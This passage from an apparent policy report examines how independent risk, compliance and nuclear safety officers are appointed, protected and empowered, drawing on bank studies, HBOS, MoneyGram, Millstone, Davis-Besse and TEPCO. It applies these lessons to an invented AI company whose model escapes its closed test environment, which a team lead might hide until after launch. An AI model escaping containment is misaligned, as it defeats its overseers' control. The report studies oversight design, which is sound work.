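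In the invented AI company, an officer under Rule 38a-1's terms could take the evaluator's logs to the independent directors, if told about them. But the rule guarantees a private meeting only once a year, and the launch is three weeks away. Rule 3.3 handles the timing better because the officer can ask for a meeting at any time, although the company could assign the chief executive to meet the officer. Neither rule lets the officer call a private meeting with independent directors at short notice, as a rule designed for this case would.

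### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks provide most of the evidence on whether risk officers who are independent of management make a company safer. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 hit hundreds of banks at once, and those banks had different arrangements for their chief risk officers.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. They began with 372 US banks but had usable data on reporting lines for only 85, mostly larger ones. The risk officer reported directly to the board in seven of those banks and to the chief executive in six. The other 72 had neither arrangement.

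The authors then compared returns on the banks' shares from July 2007 to December 2008, when the 85 banks lost 26% on average. They adjusted for size, capital, lending and other features. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did 24 to 33 percentage points better than the 72, depending on the adjustments. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did 28 to 37 points worse. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern.

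Taken literally, the estimates imply that moving the risk officer's reporting line from the chief executive to the board would have raised shareholders' returns by more than 50 percentage points, about twice what the average bank lost. A change in reporting line is unlikely to have so large an effect. One group had seven banks and the other had six, so one or two unusual cases could change the estimates substantially.

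Some of the study's other results suggest that formal structure is not enough, and that reporting directly to the board is useful only if the board wants to hear that the company should slow down. Giving the risk officer a seat on the bank's executive board made no clear difference to returns. Banks with a dedicated risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often. On the study's figures, it had to meet about six or seven times a year to make up the difference, and the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better and in some comparisons did worse, possibly because their boards had pushed for profitable risks before the crisis.

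*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) used more data and a broader measure. It scored 72 bank holding companies, which held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007, for the years 1994 to 2009. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met more often than average and had an independent director with experience in finance. The score does not include whom the officer reported to or who could dismiss them, so it measures status and attention more than independence.

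The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the sample, that loss was 4.7%. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with 5% less tail risk in comparisons between banks, and 13% less in comparisons of the same bank across years. A 13% reduction would lower the average loss from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

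This effect is modest and much easier to believe. The estimate for profits is far larger, with return on assets in the crisis years higher by 89% of the sample average. But profits were thin in those years, and the authors urge caution about the estimate's size. High-scoring banks also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference disappeared once the authors allowed for the outsized holdings of the very largest banks.

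Ellul and Yerramilli also examined the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's risk committee separately. The committee's quality accounted for most of the better results in the crisis, including fewer bad loans and lower tail risk, while the officer's relative pay was mainly associated with higher profits. The officer may matter less than directors who meet often and understand what the officer tells them.

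### Cautious banks choose strong officers

Both studies have difficulty separating the risk officer's effect from the bank's existing attitude to risk. A cautious bank probably lends carefully and also appoints a powerful risk officer, because the same people make both decisions. It would then come through a crisis better even if the officer had no effect, and giving a reckless bank an identical officer might make no difference. The studies can also understate the value of strong officers, since a bank that plans to take large risks may hire one to manage them.

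Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting line in 2006, before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused it. Their results held after they adjusted for how each bank had fared in the 1998 crisis, when Russia defaulted on its debts. This adjustment partly controls for a bank's habitual attitude to risk, but they acknowledge that they had no valid instrument, meaning something that influenced the reporting line but did not itself affect the bank's performance.

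Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything about the bank that stays constant, including a cautious culture. It does not remove the effect of a change in attitude to risk, such as when a new chief executive cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. To address this, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Tail risk was still lower where the predicted score was higher. The method assumes that the changes at similar-sized banks affected a bank's later risk only through its own risk function, which is debatable, since banks of similar size also face similar markets and regulators.

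Their evidence from 1998 strengthens the worry about selection. If banks learned from losses, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened their risk functions most afterwards. They did not, and their risk functions remained weaker than those of other banks. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a bank's business model determines both its risks and its controls.

The cleanest way around the problem is to study banks that were required to adopt risk oversight, as some were under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) explains that publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets had until July 2015 to set up a risk committee of board members. Those with over $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. *Impact of risk oversight functions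 on bank risk* (2024) compared changes in risk at banks that had to adopt these arrangements with changes at banks that did not, and compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. It found no evidence that either the committee or the officer reduced risk.

An earlier version, *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, found that banks became less risky after the law passed, but that the new officers and committees did not explain the decline near the thresholds. Anyone who looked only at the banks that appointed risk officers would have seen risk fall and credited the officers.

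Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found a similar result for risk committees. Banks that were legally required to set one up did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily before the law had lower risk, especially when the committee's members knew more about risk. The researchers also interviewed 14 chairs of bank risk committees and concluded that the committees actively monitor management, but that tasks imposed by regulators limit their time for this.

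These results are evidence against a law that only requires a company to have a risk officer. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when it lost $6 billion on trades in its London office. The results are weaker evidence against independence, because the experiment did not test an officer outside the chief executive's control. The rule that regulators proposed under Dodd-Frank had the risk officer report to the chief executive as well as the risk committee. The comparisons at the thresholds also concern mid-sized banks, while all of the large banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample already had a chief risk officer by 2008.

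None of these studies recorded who could dismiss the officer. They also measure safety largely by how shareholders fared, which is reasonable for a bank but would miss harm to outsiders.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

The only evidence on dismissal comes from individual cases, and the best known in Britain is Paul Moore's. Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, the bank that Halifax and Bank of Scotland formed when they merged in 2001. His job was to check that the bank followed its regulators' rules, including those on how it sold products to customers.

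In February 2009, Moore told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he had warned the HBOS board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. He said a senior executive had kept the warning from being properly recorded in the minutes. The chief executive, Sir James Crosby, dismissed Moore in late 2004. The bank then gave the top risk job to a sales executive who, Moore said, had never worked in risk management. Moore brought a claim for unfair treatment as a whistleblower, which HBOS settled on confidential terms.

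HBOS and Crosby said instead that Moore lost his job because the bank had reorganised its risk functions. The bank asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's allegations, and KPMG found that the evidence did not support them. KPMG also recorded colleagues' complaints about Moore's behaviour in meetings. The Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, reviewed the matter and accepted the bank's changes as appropriate. It also said that it had raised its own concerns about risk at HBOS. Crosby denied that the allegations had any substance, but resigned as the regulator's deputy chairman the day after they became public.

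KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so Moore objected that it could hardly be neutral. The regulator's view carries less weight because Crosby sat on its board from early 2004.

HBOS came close to collapse in September 2008, and Lloyds TSB agreed to take it over. The bank might have failed even if it had taken all of Moore's advice about sales, although the near-collapse made Moore look prophetic. Moore's area was regulatory risk, and much of the concern was about selling to ordinary customers, whereas the losses that ruined HBOS came mainly from corporate lending, overseas lending and its holdings of securities. The stronger criticism of HBOS came in 2013 from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which found that the bank's risk functions had low status by design. It held Crosby and the chairman, Lord Stevenson, largely responsible.

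Outsiders still cannot tell whether the bank removed the officer for raising warnings or for being difficult to work with, and it may have been both. People who repeatedly bring bad news often become difficult colleagues, particularly when they think nobody is listening. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the chief executive also decides which reason applies.

A rule like 38a-1 would have required independent directors to vote before Moore was dismissed. They might well have approved the dismissal, since they seem to have accepted KPMG's conclusions afterwards. But Crosby would have had to give them reasons, and Moore could have answered while still in the job. A 2013 European directive, which Britain also put into its own rules, similarly bars a bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role.

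### Thomas Haider and the scapegoat objection

Compliance officers have a different complaint, that the laws holding them personally liable make them scapegoats. A compliance officer writes procedures and gives advice, but the people in charge of sales or trading decide what the firm does. When the firm breaks the law, the officer's name is on the procedures and the officer's memos are the easiest evidence to find. The regulator can punish the officer and the firm can blame compliance, while executives keep the bonuses they earned from the misconduct. As a result, able people avoid the job, and those who take it define it as narrowly as they can.

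They most often cite the case of Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer from 2003 to 2008 at MoneyGram, a company that transfers money through thousands of shops and other outlets. Fraudsters used some of those outlets to collect money from people they had tricked, and some outlet owners were involved. In 2012 MoneyGram admitted criminal charges and forfeited $100 million in a deal with US prosecutors that deferred its prosecution.

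In December 2014 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider personally and sought an industry ban. Haider argued that the law allowed such penalties only against the company. A federal judge in Minnesota rejected that argument in January 2016. The two sides settled in May 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at any money transmitter.

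The objection has some force here, because FinCEN brought no similar case against the executives who ran MoneyGram's sales, although the company made money from every transfer. Penalties of this size also frighten people outside the case, since few compliance officers could pay $1 million and most will remember that figure rather than the settlement.

But Haider had considerable power, unlike the adviser in the argument. According to FinCEN, Haider had the authority to cut off outlets and supervised both the department that collected fraud complaints and the one that reported suspicious activity to the government. In the settlement, Haider accepted responsibility for failing to close particular outlets after seeing information that strongly suggested they were complicit in fraud. Haider also accepted responsibility for a structure in which the analysts who wrote the reports to the government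 generally did not receive the fraud department's information. That failing resembles OpenAI's in 2026, except that at MoneyGram both groups reported to Haider.

Regulators usually answer this objection by saying that they punish compliance officers only for serious failures. In a 2015 speech, Andrew Ceresney, then head of enforcement at the SEC, said that the agency generally acted against officers who had joined in the misconduct, misled or obstructed the regulator, or shown a "wholesale failure" to do their jobs. Under that standard, an officer should not be punished for making an honest mistake or losing an argument with the head of sales.

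Not everyone at the SEC thought the agency kept to it. Earlier that year, SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher voted against two settlements with compliance officers under Rule 206(4)-7. He argued that the rule makes the adviser responsible for adopting procedures, and that punishing the officer would discourage other officers from taking responsibility for them. The rule makes this worse because it is brief and gives the officer a title without saying how much power or responsibility comes with it. An enforcement chief's speech is also not law, and a successor can take a different view.

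Regulators can write the practical limits of a compliance officer's position into the rule itself. When the CFTC revised Rule 3.3 in 2018, it replaced the officer's duty to resolve conflicts of interest with a duty to take reasonable steps to resolve material ones. It refused the industry's request to treat the officer as a mere adviser, but its chairman, Christopher Giancarlo, said the duty now applied within the practical limits of the officer's position. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the changes as a whole weakened accountability.

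Limiting compliance officers' liability involves a trade-off. A standard that covers only wilful wrongdoing would have the same weakness as Delaware's bad-faith test. The wholesale-failure standard is better because it also covers officers who neglect their jobs. It would probably have applied to Haider too, given what he admitted, so the case that compliance officers cite most does not show that they need more protection than regulators already say they give.

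The lack of cases against MoneyGram's sales executives is harder to defend. The SM&CR has an advantage here because the head of a large business line can be a senior manager with their own duties, so regulators have less reason to pursue only the compliance officer. A law could also tie compliance officers' liability more closely to what they control. An officer who cannot stop a transaction should not have to answer for it as though they had approved it, but any officer can fairly answer for failing to pass on what they knew, as British money-laundering reporting officers already do. That duty is reasonable for someone with secure tenure and a private line to the directors, but much less so for someone in Moore's position, whom the chief executive could dismiss for fulfilling it.

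## Authority over operations: safety officers at nuclear plants

Most of the officers described so far can only advise, report or refuse to sign. At a nuclear plant, someone must also be able to stop the work, sometimes within minutes, even though a large idle reactor can cost its owner several hundred thousand dollars a day or more in lost electricity sales. Nuclear regulators have therefore had to decide who may order a halt, who judges whether one is needed, and whether the same person can do both.

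### Why the licensee stays responsible

The licensee, the organisation that holds the licence to run a nuclear site, is legally responsible for the site's safety. In a 2025 report printed by the German parliament, the German government explains that a licensee cannot delegate this responsibility and must rank safety above every operational concern. The licensee controls the money, staff and equipment. If a safety officer or government inspector shared the legal responsibility, managers could say after an accident that that person had agreed with them.

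The licensee earns its income from running the plant, so regulators also want people who aren't responsible for production to judge safety. In *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says a person can show independence by having no line responsibility for an activity, no vested interest in it and no part in developing the decision.

The last condition is hard to reconcile with giving a safety officer the power to stop the reactor, because a person who regularly decides whether the reactor runs is helping to run it. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025), a voluntary guide from the British nuclear industry, allows overseers to give advice but not to become part of the process. It says that anyone who recently took part in a decision should leave its review to a colleague.

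Nuclear plants usually divide responsibility for safety. Control room operators can shut the reactor down, and must do so when it goes outside certain written limits. People further from production judge whether the limits are right and whether managers respect them.

### Four roles in three countries

Since 1992, Germany's *Ordinance concerning the nuclear safety officer and the notification of nuclear incidents* (AtSMV) has required the operator to appoint a nuclear safety officer in writing and promptly tell the supervising authority who the officer is and what position they hold. The operator must also give written notice if that position changes or the officer leaves. The officer mainly evaluates incidents and checks the reports on them.

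Those reports cover events well short of an accident. The German authorities' summary of the *Nuclear Safety Officer and Reporting Ordinance* gives deadlines ranging from immediate notice for acute safety deficiencies to ten working days. However, it is the operator who must report, and the ordinance gives the officer no separate line to the authority and no power to stop the reactor. The written notices offer the officer some protection, since an official who learns of a demotion can ask why, but the operator can remove the officer without the authority's consent.

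German law protects radiation protection officers, who hold a related post, much better. Under the Radiation Protection Act, an employer can dismiss such an officer only for a cause grave enough to justify dismissal without notice, and this protection lasts for a year after the officer gives up the post. An employer who rejects the officer's proposal for fixing a defect must explain why in writing and send the regulatory authority a copy. If the employer fails to do so, the officer may go to the authority directly. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, but the Act is still one of the better models for laws meant to enable officers to disagree with their employers.

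Japan's chief reactor engineer has more authority. The company that runs the plant chooses the chief from people who hold a state licence for the job. The chief supervises operational safety, and the people who operate the reactor must by law follow the chief's safety instructions. So the chief can order them to stop work without first persuading a committee.

The post is poorly protected. The operator must notify the regulator when it appoints or removes a chief, and the regulator can order the operator to replace a chief who breaks the law, but it cannot order the operator to keep a good one. The chief also has no special channel for reporting to the regulator, only the right every nuclear worker has to report a violation.

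British law relies on a nuclear safety committee, which every licensed site must have. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* sets out the committee's rules. The licensee appoints at least seven members, and ONR can reject any of them. At least one must be independent of the licensee's operation, and a meeting is valid only if an independent member attends. ONR does not consider members independent if they benefit from the licensee in any way beyond their committee fee, which rules out its employees, directors and consultants. A seven-member committee can therefore have six members who are not independent, though ONR also looks for internal members who feel able to challenge.

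The committee can only advise, and managers make the decision. ONR does not allow the terms of reference to require the committee's approval, since that would blur who is responsible. The licensee must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR counts something as advice only if ignoring it could seriously affect safety or break a licence condition. A licensee might therefore be tempted to classify an inconvenient warning as a comment, but the comment would still appear in the record.

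Most British licensees also have an internal regulator, a team of employees who inspect the company much as ONR does. The licence conditions do not name such a team, but ONR ordinarily expects one or something equivalent. The team reports to the most senior safety director, through whom it has access to the board. It should be free to examine anything, and it can send managers a formal letter of concern. Managers who decide not to act on a letter should record why.

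ONR wants the team to be able to advise a halt. At certain hold points, such as a plant's return to service, it also wants work to wait until the team agrees. The Safety Directors Forum describes the same arrangement more cautiously, saying that the manager should take the team's findings into account but remains responsible for the decision. If the team objects to a restart, the plant stays shut under ONR's approach until the team agrees, but under the Forum's the manager can restart it after considering the objection.

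| Question | German nuclear safety officer | Japanese chief reactor engineer | UK nuclear safety committee | UK internal regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The operator | The operator, from licensed candidates | The licensee, subject to ONR's veto | The licensee |
| Who hears the warning? | The operator's management | Operators and management | The board or senior managers | The safety director and, through them, the board |
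| Power to stop work? | No | Yes, through binding safety instructions | No | Can advise a halt; may have to agree at hold points |
| What protects the post? | Notice to the authority of a change or departure | Notice to the regulator of removal | ONR approves the committee's terms of reference | ONR's guidance and its control over reorganisations |
| A legal line of its own to the regulator? | No | None beyond any worker's right to report | No, but the licensee must send its records | No, though ONR encourages contact |

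None of the four roles has a legally guaranteed private channel to the regulator. In Britain, practice partly makes up for this. The Safety Directors Forum encourages confidential exchanges between internal and external regulators. In guidance issued in August 2026, ONR tells its inspectors to talk regularly with the internal regulator, support its independence, and avoid undermining it in front of colleagues. These arrangements depend on goodwill, and an internal regulator who fears losing their job may say little that management has not already approved.

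Health and safety representatives have the most secure access to the regulator of any employees at a British nuclear plant. Unlike safety officers, they are appointed by trade unions rather than managers, and they have a legal right to investigate hazards and to speak for employees in discussions with the regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects them to try a senior manager or union official first and to contact ONR if a serious problem remains. It advises inspectors to meet them, preferably without managers present. Representatives deal mainly with the health and safety of the workforce, and few could judge a dispute about reactor physics.

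### The American approach

The United States has no close equivalent of the German or Japanese officer. The U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* requires directors and responsible officers to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of serious defects. Otherwise, the American system is meant to let anyone at the plant speak to the regulator.

The NRC began placing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Resident inspectors have an office on site, can enter almost any part of the plant unannounced, and read the plant's internal problem reports. The NRC reassigns them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. A plant typically has about two resident inspectors and several hundred employees, so the inspectors can check only a sample of the work.

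A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids licensees and their contractors to punish an employee for raising a safety concern, whether with the employer or with the NRC. The NRC can fine a company that does so and can suspend or revoke its licence. The employee has to seek reinstatement and back pay separately, through the Department of Labor, and may have lost the job long before anyone rules on the case.

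Most plants also run an employee concerns programme, an office outside the line of management where workers can report problems, often in confidence. The NRC encourages these programmes but does not generally require them. The company pays the programme's staff and decides how much power they have. The number of complaints the NRC receives is hard to interpret, because both a good programme and one that nobody trusts reduce it.

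Statistics on the European arrangements are little better. In the report printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German government notes that fewer events now have human or organisational causes, but considers the total too small for the decline to be a useful measure. ONR warns inspectors that a licensee can satisfy the rules on safety committees without having an effective committee. Individual failures are more informative because they at least show how far a particular warning got.

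### Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer, realised that operators at Unit 1 routinely moved all the reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, sometimes much sooner after shutdown than the unit's licensing documents allowed. Newly removed fuel gives off a lot of heat, and the company had not shown that the pool's cooling would be sufficient if equipment failed. Moving the fuel early shortened the shutdown and saved money.

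The plant already had an employee concerns programme, safety review committees and resident inspectors. Galatis argued the point inside the company for years before petitioning the NRC in August 1995. The NRC's inspector general then found that agency staff had known about the practice and allowed it to continue. Managers had disputed his warning and the regulator had grown used to the practice, so neither acted to stop it.

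All three reactors were out of service by the end of March 1996, and the NRC required a vote of its commissioners before any could restart. An NRC review team concluded that, for years, Millstone had not tolerated dissent. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to hire an outside organisation to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. Little Harbor Consultants took on the work, interviewed staff, examined how the company treated individual complaints, and reported to both the NRC and management. A separate order required outside engineers to check the company's repairs to its design records and safety systems.

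Unit 3 restarted in mid-1998 and Unit 2 in 1999. The company closed Unit 1 permanently. The NRC lifted the order on employee concerns in March 1999, after it and the consultants concluded that staff had become more willing to speak up.

The improvement was probably real, but it is hard to credit the concerns programme alone, because Millstone had such a programme before and it failed. This time there was also an outsider whom management could not overrule. The company was losing money on idle reactors and needed the outsider's good opinion to restart them, which gave the outsider leverage that few safety officers will ever have.

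### Davis-Besse

In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of certain reactors to look for cracks in the nozzles where control rods pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. It wanted the plants at highest risk to finish by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, preferred to wait for its refuelling shutdown the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then accepted a shutdown in mid-February 2002 instead.

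In March, workers found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

There had been plenty of signs. Photographs from the refuelling stop in 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters in the building's air monitors so often that staff changed them every day or two. Engineers had proposed since about 1990 cutting openings in the structure around the lid to make inspection and cleaning easier, but managers repeatedly put the work off.

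Davis-Besse had a quality assurance department, a company safety review board, an ombudsman for employees' concerns and resident inspectors. Many people had seen part of the evidence, but the company treated each sign as a maintenance nuisance. FirstEnergy's own investigation blamed a focus on production combined with doing only the minimum regulators required.

One engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, tried to clean the lid in 2000, but the plant restarted with deposits still on it. FirstEnergy dismissed him in 2002, which he called retaliation for raising concerns. In 2008 a jury convicted him of helping to conceal the lid's condition from the NRC. The employee closest to a danger may both warn about it and sign the paperwork that hides it, particularly when there is no honest way to finish the job on schedule.

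The NRC had the power to close the plant and did not use it. Its inspector general concluded that staff had let the reactor run past the deadline largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also found that the agency in practice demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although the legal question was whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety. A safety officer with the power to stop work faces the same temptation to wait for proof, and that power is of little use if the officer must prove danger first.

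Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy replaced managers and created a vice-president for oversight outside the plant's own management. The NRC required annual outside assessments for five years, and in 2003 it ordered regular inspections of reactor lids across the industry. In 2010, workers at Davis-Besse found cracks in 24 of the 69 nozzles on the replacement lid, before leaks had caused serious corrosion. This is some of the better evidence that a reform worked, though it supports the inspection order more than the new vice-president, because the order required inspections on a schedule that the plant's managers could not postpone.

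### TEPCO

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) hid cracks and falsified inspection records at its reactors during the 1980s and 1990s. In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi for the American manufacturer General Electric, wrote to the Japanese government about a concealed crack. Officials asked TEPCO about it and let the company learn who had complained. They did not make the matter public until August 2002, when they announced 29 suspected cases of falsification.

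TEPCO's plants had chief reactor engineers with authority over safe operation throughout those years, but the post did not prevent the concealment. An officer with power to stop a reactor needs accurate records, and at TEPCO the people who made the records were hiding the problem. The first outsider to report the problem depended on officials who sent the question back to the company.

Japan's rules help explain why so many people went along with the falsification, though they don't excuse it. The country had no standard for how large a crack an operating reactor could safely tolerate, and in practice expected equipment to stay as good as new. Maintenance staff who believed a small crack was harmless could report it and face a long shutdown, or leave it out of the report.

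TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut down for inspections. Japan adopted standards for judging cracks in operating plants and tightened the law on inspections. TEPCO strengthened its internal audits and promised openness. In 2007 it admitted many more cases of data falsification from before 2002 that its first investigation had missed.

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers received a calculation that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. They briefed a senior nuclear executive, who asked a professional society to study the method further and did not order new defences in the meantime. TEPCO did not give the figure to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. The reforms of 2002 had dealt with false records, but the tsunami estimate had not been falsified. No one outside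 the production side of the company had the job of insisting that the board decide what to do about it.

In 2013 TEPCO created a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office that reported to its board. Its first head was John Crofts, a former safety director of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and the office resembled a British internal regulator. Unlike the chief reactor engineer, it was independent of plant managers, but its role did not include operating the reactors. A committee of outside experts that TEPCO had set up also monitored the reforms.

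Most published accounts of the office's effect come from TEPCO or that committee, so they have the same weakness as the PRA's survey of its own banks. In 2020 an employee at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and intruder-detection equipment was broken without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the Japanese regulator barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant, which prevented a restart, and kept the ban until December 2023. These were security failures, and an office concerned with reactor safety may have had little to do with them, but they still count against the larger claim that reporting to the board had changed how the company handled problems.

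### Limits, licences and inspectors

Officers at nuclear plants rely heavily on three things that their job descriptions do not supply.

The first is a written limit. Under the conditions reproduced in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), a British licensee must produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case is a documented argument that the operation is safe within specified limits. These limits become operating rules, and once ONR has approved a rule, the licensee cannot change it alone. American plants have similar limits, many of which give operators a fixed number of hours to fix a fault or shut down. An operator who sees a reading outside the limit does not have to persuade anyone that the reactor is in danger. AI developers have no agreed limits of this kind for their models. The Japanese experience with cracks is a reason not to set them hastily,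 because staff will be tempted to hide breaches of a limit they think is absurd.

An officer's advice also carries more weight when the company could lose its permission to operate. Revoking a licence is so drastic that regulators seldom need to do it, and they rely mostly on smaller powers. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can direct a licensee to shut down any plant or process, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to restart it. ONR can also halt an experiment, and it can halt a reorganisation that may affect safety, which makes it harder for a company to remove its internal regulator by merging the team into another department.

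A regulator with these powers needs inspectors to know when to use them. According to the report printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, German officials ask executives about their safety priorities, then ask middle managers and other staff how those priorities reached them. They also read the company's annual goals, meeting agendas and slides. These are sensible ways to check a safety officer's position too, since an officer may have an impressive title but never appear on an agenda. At Millstone and Davis-Besse, though, inspectors were on site for years while the problem continued.

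If British nuclear licence conditions applied to the invented AI company, its closed test environment would be an operating limit, and the model's escape would breach it. The person appointed by the company to supervise the test would have to report the breach to the company at once, and the company would have to act and investigate. ONR could order the tests to stop. The supervisor might well be the team lead, so the first report could still depend on someone who wants to wait until after the launch, but waiting three weeks would break a licence condition.

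## A personal duty to tell the regulator

None of the four nuclear roles carries a personal duty to tell the regulator anything. When a plant has an incident that must be reported, the duty falls on the company, and its managers decide what goes into the report. Some laws in finance, and one in the American nuclear industry, place the duty on a particular person instead. That person can be punished for keeping quiet, even if everyone else in the company wanted them to.

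### Who must report and who may

When a duty to report falls on a company, the company pays the fine for failing to report, and its managers can weigh the likely fine against the bad publicity from reporting. California's SB 53, for example, puts this kind of duty on AI developers, which have 15 days to report a serious safety incident.

A right to report gives a person permission to do so, and often some protection from retaliation. In Britain, anyone who suspects money laundering can report it to the National Crime Agency (NCA), but members of the public face no penalty if they don't.

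A personal duty to report exposes an officer to punishment for staying silent. Suppose a chief executive wants to hold back bad news until after a product launch. With no duty, the officer risks nothing by staying silent and may lose their job for speaking up. A right to report makes speaking up safer, but the officer still faces no penalty for silence, and the chief executive can still ask why the officer chose to hurt the company. Under a personal duty, an officer who stays silent can be fined, lose their career or go to prison. The chief executive can't lift that penalty, and FCA rules even forbid a firm to pay an employee's FCA fine. The officer can truthfully say that they have to report, so the two of them only have to discuss how to describe the problem accurately.

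### The disclosure rule for British senior managers

The last of the four rules in the FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016) requires senior managers to "disclose appropriately any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice". They must volunteer this information, whereas more junior staff normally only have to answer openly when a regulator asks.

FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* (2016) sets no fixed deadline, but it requires managers whose job includes reporting to the regulator to promptly pass on anything they know that is likely to be of material significance. If the information concerns someone else's area, a manager may normally assume that the responsible colleague is dealing with it, but the FCA expects them to ask if they aren't sure. This duty to ask is aimed at gaps like the one between OpenAI's teams in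 the summer of 2026, though it binds only the most senior people.

Under the FCA's guidance, senior managers must sometimes report their own superiors. For example, if the foreign head office of a London branch insists on a plan that the branch's senior manager thinks will break British rules, the manager should promptly tell the regulator. Managers must also report facts about themselves, such as a prosecution for fraud. They don't have to hand over confidential legal advice, but they can't withhold a fact just because a lawyer has also written about it.

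A manager can decide not to report a matter. The FCA considers whether they made reasonable enquiries and thought it through before deciding, so the manager can defend a careful decision that later turns out to be wrong.

Breaking the rule is misconduct, not a crime. The regulators can fine the manager, with no upper limit, or ban them from senior posts. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld a ban on Jes Staley, the former Barclays chief executive, over a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA relied on the disclosure rule among others. The case shows that the rule can end a career, but it concerned a chief executive's own affairs, so it is little evidence of whether managers volunteer bad news about their firms.

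### The money-laundering reporting officer

Banks, casinos, many law firms and other British businesses at high risk of handling criminal money appoint a "nominated officer" to deal with suspicions. In a financial firm this is usually the money-laundering reporting officer, who also oversees the firm's controls. Law Commission's *Anti-money laundering* (2019), a review by the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, explains how a suspicion travels:

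1. An employee who suspects a customer of money laundering must tell the nominated officer or the NCA as soon as practicable. Failing to do so is a crime.
2. The nominated officer evaluates what the employee has said and independently decides whether there are grounds for suspicion.
3. If there are, and the information could help to identify the launderer or find the money, the officer must report it to the NCA as soon as practicable.

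The Gambling Commission's *Failing to report (nominated officer)* warns gambling operators that an officer who fails to report can go to prison for up to five years. Section 331 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, headed *Failure to disclose*, sets out the offence for high-risk businesses such as banks. The offence depends on what the officer knew, suspected or had reasonable grounds to suspect, whatever the chief executive thought. Because reasonable grounds are enough, an officer can't escape liability by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion from what staff have told them.

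The threshold for suspicion is low. The courts have held that a person suspects something if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of it, although vague unease is not enough. The money can come from a crime of any kind and any value.

A report can also stop the transaction. Handling money that one suspects to be criminal is an offence, so a firm that wants to go ahead asks the NCA for consent and waits. The NCA has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the transaction is held for another 31 days, and a judge can extend the hold by up to 186 more days. The reporting officer can therefore halt a transaction without management's agreement, which most compliance officers cannot do.

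### Directors of American nuclear firms

A 1974 American law requires directors and responsible officers of nuclear firms to notify the NRC immediately of serious defects. The NRC's detailed rules are in 10 CFR Part 21, which eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) reproduces as it stood in June 2026. A responsible officer is a president, vice-president or other person with executive authority over the work. The duty begins when that person has information that reasonably indicates a defect, or a breach of the rules, that could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety.

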